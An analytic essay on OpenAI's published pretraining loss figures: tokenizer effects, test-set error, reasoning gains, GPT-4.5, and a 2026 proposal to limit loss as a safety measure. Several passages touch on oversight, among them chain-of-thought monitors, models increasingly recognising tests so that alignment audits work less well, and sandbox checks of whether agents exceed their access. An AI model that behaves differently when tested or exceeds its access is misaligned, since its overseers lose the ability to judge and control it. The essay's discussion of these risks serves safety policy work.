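OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the period. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o in 2024. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for this.

The loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. If a model's penalties on a passage add up to 91 and the tokenizer divides the passage into 100 tokens, the loss is 0.91. If another tokenizer divides it into 95, a model that predicts the whole passage equally well has a loss of 0.96. An uncorrected switch to longer tokens would therefore make later models look worse than they are, and could hide some progress in the flat stretch after GPT-4. The switch would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

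Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested that companies with different tokenizers could report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total penalty by the number of bytes in the text, so it doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. If the passage above is 400 bytes long, the result is 0.33 bits per byte with either tokenizer.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written on AI scaling, worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and says OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out data is small.

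How much that matters depends on the kind of error. If penalties on individual tokens typically vary by about 2 and are independent, the random error in the average is about 0.002 with a million tokens and 0.02 with 10,000. An error of 0.02 is almost a year of progress at the earlier rate. But every model predicts the same text, so an unusually difficult passage raises all their losses, and the differences between models are more reliable than the losses themselves. Random error could make it unclear whether GPT-4 or GPT-5.2 has the lower loss, but it is unlikely to explain a drop of 0.15.

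A more serious possibility is that later models improved more on this particular code than elsewhere. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the routine pretraining choices, and a larger share would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase. Researchers who spend years choosing methods that reduce the loss on one small dataset may also end up with methods that suit it unusually well. It is somewhat reassuring that Anthropic's own loss curve also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the curve in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

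OpenAI probably used different test sets in 2023 and 2026. Both came from its internal codebase, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the newer one as a fixed snapshot of company code. But Pachocki calls the newer one the "current" main evaluation dataset, which implies there were earlier ones. In 2023 OpenAI described its dataset as large, while Mowshowitz reports that the newer one is small.

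GPT-4's loss was also about 9% lower on the 2023 plot than in the newer series. If a "word" in the older plot was longer than a token, the loss per token was even lower and the gap is wider. Converting to the new tokenizer could close the gap only if it divided the code into about 9% fewer tokens. Checking the later models' losses against the 2023 curve would therefore be a mistake.

### What post-training adds

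In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining. It was then reasonable to hope that a forecast of pretraining loss would capture most of what determined a model's abilities.

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement, reports that GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, and that o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

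Pretraining loss cannot reflect this kind of gain, because it depends only on the probability the model assigns to each next token in existing text. If the text contains "37 × 48 =", the model has to assign a probability to the answer immediately. A reasoning model can normally first write that 37 × 50 is 1,850, then subtract 74 to get 1,776, but it cannot write these steps when its loss is being calculated. Pachocki lists this as a weakness of the measure, saying that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without reducing its loss. Companies also measure loss on the base model, before it has learned to reason this way.

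OpenAI's models had the fastest gain in measured ability during years when their pretraining loss barely changed, which shows the size of the omission. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks. The score grew almost twice as fast in the later two years of the data as in the earlier two, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. According to a comment in the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, this acceleration was mainly in OpenAI's models. The commenter found no such change in 2024 for Anthropic's models, which began to improve faster in a similar way only in late 2025.

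Pretraining may have contributed more to OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 than Mowshowitz allows. He concludes that, with the exception of GPT-4.5, the progress came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pachocki says that GPT-4's productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning motivated OpenAI to develop the ability further, and the reinforcement learning had to start from a model that could already do some of it. Two base models with the same loss on company code could also respond differently to post-training, for example if one had been trained on many more worked solutions to mathematics problems.

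According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software, such as tools for running code, lets it apply the knowledge. A loss forecast covers only pretraining.

### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 was a test of what lower loss brings without reasoning training. OpenAI called the model Orion during development. In November 2024, *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*, in *The Information*, reported that employees who had tried it found it better than earlier models, but by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some researchers thought it was not reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes, partly because it struggled with coding questions unlike those in its training data.

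OpenAI released the model in February 2025. In April, three people who had worked on it discussed the training run with chief executive Sam Altman in a recorded conversation. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining, said the team had aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4 and felt it had reached this in terms of effective compute, which counts improvements in methods as if they were additional computation.

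Daniel Selsam, a researcher on the project, said that the test loss of GPT models scales predictably, and that lower loss makes a model more intelligent in ways that are hard to describe beforehand. He thought this had happened with GPT-4.5, and that it had subtle abilities nobody had specifically expected.

The speakers did not give a predicted loss or a final one, so their account supports the claim that scaling continued to work but does not show how accurate any forecast was. The run was also not a clean test, because a forecast from small runs assumes that the training recipe stays the same. Paino said that the team kept improving the training after the run had started, and that some of these changes helped more than expected. He also said that the team discovered along the way that some of the methods in the run had scaled well and others had not.

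The 2026 figures support the team on the main point. GPT-4.5 was a clear improvement in loss, the measure that OpenAI had forecast for GPT-4. The other models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 had roughly the same loss as each other, and OpenAI did not release another base model with a loss similar to GPT-4.5's until GPT-5.5, over a year later.

Its benchmark scores show what that improvement was worth. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's launch page, compares it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

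| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all three. It beat o3-mini in factual knowledge, which a larger model can store more of, but o3-mini, a much smaller model with reasoning training, was far ahead in mathematics. So the reports that GPT-4.5 was disappointing are compatible with the team's account of a successful training run. By early 2025 people were comparing GPT-4.5 with reasoning models as well as with GPT-4, and its lower loss did less to improve the abilities they had come to value.

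In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in favour of GPT-4.1, which it said performed as well or better on many important tasks at a much lower cost. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5, released that August, was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, because OpenAI had focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

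## How the claim changed beliefs about scaling

In 2023, OpenAI claimed to have predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, but warned in the same report that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. Over the next few years, some people who used the result included this warning, while others treated the forecasts as evidence that abilities, or intelligence itself, grow predictably with spending.

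### How far people stretched the claim

A few weeks after GPT-4 came out, Samuel Bowman, a New York University researcher then working at Anthropic, reproduced OpenAI's plot of the loss forecast in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*. He used it to support his first point, that language models "predictably get more capable with increasing investment, even without targeted innovation". That claim goes further than the plot, which shows only loss. But his next point was that many important behaviours emerge unpredictably, and he explained that researchers usually can't use a forecast of pretraining loss to predict when a particular skill will appear.

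Sam Altman was also cautious. In November 2023, he told the *Financial Times* that predicting what OpenAI's next model could do was a "fun guessing game" until the company trained it. He said OpenAI was trying to get better at such predictions for safety reasons, but he could not say exactly what GPT-5 would do that GPT-4 had not.

Greg Brockman described the result more loosely in a TED talk in April 2023, saying that OpenAI had been able to predict performance on coding problems from models 1,000 or 10,000 times smaller. The published coding forecast covered only part of one benchmark, and the figure of 10,000 came from the loss forecast. Both figures also refer to training compute rather than model size. If model size and training data grow in equal proportion, a model trained with 1,000 times less compute is only about 32 times smaller.

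GPT-4's abilities surprised many people, and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, wanted to be less surprised in future. In his June 2023 essay *What Will GPT-2030 Look Like?*, he combined scaling laws with trends in computing power, data, benchmark scores and the speed at which models run. He expected a 2030 model to be better than humans at coding, hacking and mathematics. He also estimated that its developer could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. These bold conclusions don't depend on OpenAI's forecasts having been accurate. Steinhardt also gave ranges, which OpenAI had not done.

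The clearest example of stretching the claim is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He argued that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was strikingly plausible, mainly by extrapolating from past growth in compute and in the efficiency of training methods. In a note, he answered the objection that scaling laws hold only for loss, citing OpenAI's plot of coding pass rates. He wrote that benchmark performance also scales consistently, and that researchers usually just need to find the right graph.

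The plot is weak evidence for this because it covers only 23 problems from one benchmark, and later studies found smooth trends on some benchmarks but not on others. Finding the right graph after seeing the results also does not show that anyone could have picked it beforehand.

In February 2025, Altman also made a broader claim in *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that spending more appeared to bring "continuous and predictable gains". Loss follows a roughly similar pattern, but nobody has shown that intelligence does, and intelligence has no agreed unit.

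The belief also influenced how OpenAI planned its models. *GPT 4.5* quotes a speaker who says that the company used each whole number in the GPT series to mark a hundredfold increase. With the exponent that Kaplan's team measured in 2020, a hundredfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 21%. OpenAI could therefore plan a new generation around an expected improvement in loss without knowing which abilities the model would gain.

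### The case against relying on loss

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against this kind of reasoning in *AI Scaling Myths* (2024). They argued that a scaling law describes how well a model predicts the next word, but users care mostly about what it can do, and no comparable law governs when new abilities appear. They accepted that larger models had brought new abilities so far, but argued that no measured regularity justified confidence that this would continue.

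They added that even a perfect scaling law predicts only the loss a developer would get if it trained a larger model on enough good data, not whether the data exist or whether the model would be worth its cost. They already saw commercial pressure towards smaller models in 2024, a year before OpenAI released GPT-5, which was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and early advocate of scaling, made a similar complaint in a 2021 debate about AI forecasting. In *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, he objected to judging GPT-3 by its position on a trend line. He wrote that the model's impact had "nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank", a standard collection of English text.

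Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on that collection, against a previous best of 35.8 among models not trained on it, so the loss fell from 3.58 to 3.02. Those figures give no sign that the model could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. In *are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter repeated Gwern's objection in response to the argument that better metrics make abilities predictable.

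Even if loss tracks ability, there is no reason to think that equal drops in loss mean equal gains in ability. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares loss to reaction time in humans, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. A drop of 0.05 in loss might improve ability only a little at one point on the scale and a great deal at another.

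The reply is partly theoretical. To keep getting better at predicting varied text, a model has to learn whatever helps with prediction, including facts, programming conventions and the steps of an argument. Loss could in principle keep falling as predicted without models seeming any smarter, though it is hard to see what they would then be learning. The history of OpenAI's models also supports the reply. Large drops in loss came with new abilities, including the results on open mathematics problems in 2026, two years after Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

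This reply gives a fairly convincing reason to expect something new from a model with a much lower loss, but it does not resolve the complaint that nobody can say what it will be. An expectation of general improvement may be enough for an investor, but a developer deciding whether to strengthen its defences against a model that can attack computer systems needs to know about that particular ability.

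In late 2024, when the press reported that OpenAI's next model was disappointing, both sides of the debate often confused three claims that need different evidence: that loss had stopped falling as the scaling laws predicted, that benchmark scores were rising more slowly, and that new models felt like a smaller step forward. Ilya Sutskever, who had by then left OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Altman posted that "there is no wall". Neither statement described GPT-4.5 well when it came out a few months later, because its loss was clearly lower than GPT-4's but many users were still unimpressed.

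### Forecasting in safety policies

Companies began publishing formal safety policies in 2023, and these policies relied mainly on testing models during and after training.

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. Such a policy sets out dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards a developer must have in place before continuing with a model that has them. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three tied the timing of tests to growth in effective compute.

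| Policy | When the developer would test again |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | After every twofold increase |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | After every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (as an aim) |

Scaling laws still played a part in how Anthropic suggested measuring effective compute. It proposed tracking a model's capabilities, using a metric such as loss on a test set. If older methods need 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 10²⁵, the new model counts as a fourfold increase in effective compute, although the developer used no more computation than before.

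Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning when a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous ability. The tests were a fourfold increase apart, so a model that just passed one should reach the next before it becomes dangerous. The schedule therefore also relied on a forecast that abilities develop gradually enough to show some sign at a sixth of the compute needed for the dangerous ability.

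The evidence on emergent abilities gives some reason to doubt that they always do. PaLM beat chance on the test of word meanings described earlier, with about five times as much compute as models that did no better than guessing. That gap is smaller than the buffer, although the comparison is between different model families and uses a harsh metric, and a safety team would look for weaker signs than a passing score.

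OpenAI gave forecasting a more explicit role. In a statement for the US Senate, Aleksander Madry, who led the company's Preparedness team, described the team's work as research, evaluations, monitoring and "forecasting of catastrophic risk". In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI said it would forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare safety and security measures. However, the framework's conditions depended on test results, and it did not require a successful forecast before a training run could start.

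Later versions kept this balance. In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic asked staff to forecast informally whether further training would improve a model's test results before the next full round of testing. These forecasts cover a much shorter horizon than OpenAI's 1,000-fold extrapolation and start from tests of an existing model. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI described a growing set of automated evaluations, backed by closer expert study. It also required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, where waiting until release would be too late.

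That last requirement makes early warning more valuable, because a developer can't protect a model during training if it learns of the danger only when training ends. Frequent testing helps, as long as the tests cover the right ability. OpenAI also relied on testing when it judged that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

### The proposal to limit loss

In an essay published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki disclosed the company's loss figures and proposed that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He gave the example of a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

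Pachocki worried mainly about AI speeding up research on pretraining. After OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems, he thought a similarly sudden run of discoveries in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. He expected AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not quickly enough. He also expected current methods of auditing alignment to work less well, because models were becoming better at recognising tests.

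*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), a news report carried by bdnews24, quotes Altman calling the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". But PYMNTS pointed out that Pachocki set no initial limit or date. Hindustan Times asked whether rival companies and developers who release their models' weights publicly would accept a cap.

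Microsoft responded by publishing the loss of MAI-2 Base. The comparison was unusually easy to arrange because Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI and has a licence to its technology. Anthropic had said it preferred to evaluate capabilities, but it published its own loss curve in December.

Staff at METR were broadly in favour. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to track and to set limits around. A colleague, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure that it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from more efficient training. If new methods halve the compute needed for a given loss, a developer under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP can train a model that would previously have needed twice as much compute, whereas a cap on loss would still make the developer stop at the same loss as before.

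A limit on loss would also give the GPT-4 forecasting method a new use, which Pachocki does not discuss. A developer would want to know before an expensive run whether the model's loss would fall below the limit. On the invented curve from earlier sections, where GPT-4's loss is 1.25 and the floor is 1, a limit of 1.20 would allow a run with 9.3 times GPT-4's compute. If the forecast loss could be wrong by 1% in either direction, the compute allowed could be anywhere from 5.2 to 17 times GPT-4's. A developer with an accurate scaling law could plan a run close to the limit, while others would have to leave a wide margin or measure the loss during training and be ready to stop.

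### Does a low loss mean a dangerous model?

In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, the engineering blogger O'Shei (2026) welcomed the published figures but rejected their use as a limit. He objected that perplexity "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key", a password that gives software access to an online service. He would rather developers tested models in isolated environments, to see which tasks the models complete and whether they stay within the limits on their access.

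PYMNTS contrasted the proposal with a finding by Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. The finding is probably from *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026), which is dated February and so was not written in reply to Pachocki. The researchers studied the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones. They proved that if, at every length, a Transformer of a common type copies some string correctly and with high confidence, then it copies some other long strings wrongly with almost as low a loss.

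A model copying a string of 999 zeros followed by a one may assign such a high probability to zeros that it gives the final one only 0.1%, and so gets the string wrong. The loss on that digit is 6.9, but averaged over 1,000 digits it adds just 0.007. Veličković and colleagues tested a small Transformer and Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open models, on strings like this and on strings of only zeros. As the strings grew longer, the chance of copying the final one correctly collapsed and the difference in average loss between the two kinds of string shrank, although Gemma's results were noisier.

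They also showed that loss can favour the less accurate of two models, because it rewards well-judged confidence as well as correct answers. Suppose that two models answer yes-or-no questions, each always with the same confidence:

| | Accuracy | Confidence in its answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant model | 50% | 60% | 0.71 |
| Confident model | 70% | 90% | 0.76 |

The confident model is far more useful, but its wrong answers are penalized so heavily that its loss is higher. It would need an accuracy above 72% to have the lower loss. The researchers also followed a model through training on another simple task and found that such reversals happened mainly when the test data differed from the training data.

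These results are a good reason not to read much into small differences in loss, such as 0.69 versus 0.71. They are weaker evidence against the trend Pachocki relies on, because the examples isolate a particular failure. None of them shows that a model's loss could fall by a quarter on a large body of varied text without the model becoming more capable. The finding about unfamiliar data is a bigger problem for a limit, which would have to use loss on company code to judge abilities in biology or persuasion.

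Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. In 2023, OpenAI hoped to forecast particular abilities and prepare for them. His proposal requires only the weaker belief that something important will appear as the loss falls, which the record supports better. But there may be little time to agree on a limit. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities at a loss of 0.70. At the rate METR measured for OpenAI's released models after February 2026, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that level in under five months.

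The proposal also assumes, on poor evidence, that models within the limit are reasonably safe. OpenAI's reasoning models had already shown that abilities can grow quickly while pretraining loss barely changes. Microsoft's model raises the same problem. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) describes what appears to be the same system, with 2.8 trillion parameters, which Microsoft had pretrained in 38 days and was still post-training in mid-October. Its loss is close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, so a limit on loss would treat the two alike, however each company post-trained its model. Unless the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal cover post-training, a developer could stop at the agreed loss and keep making its models more dangerous through post-training.
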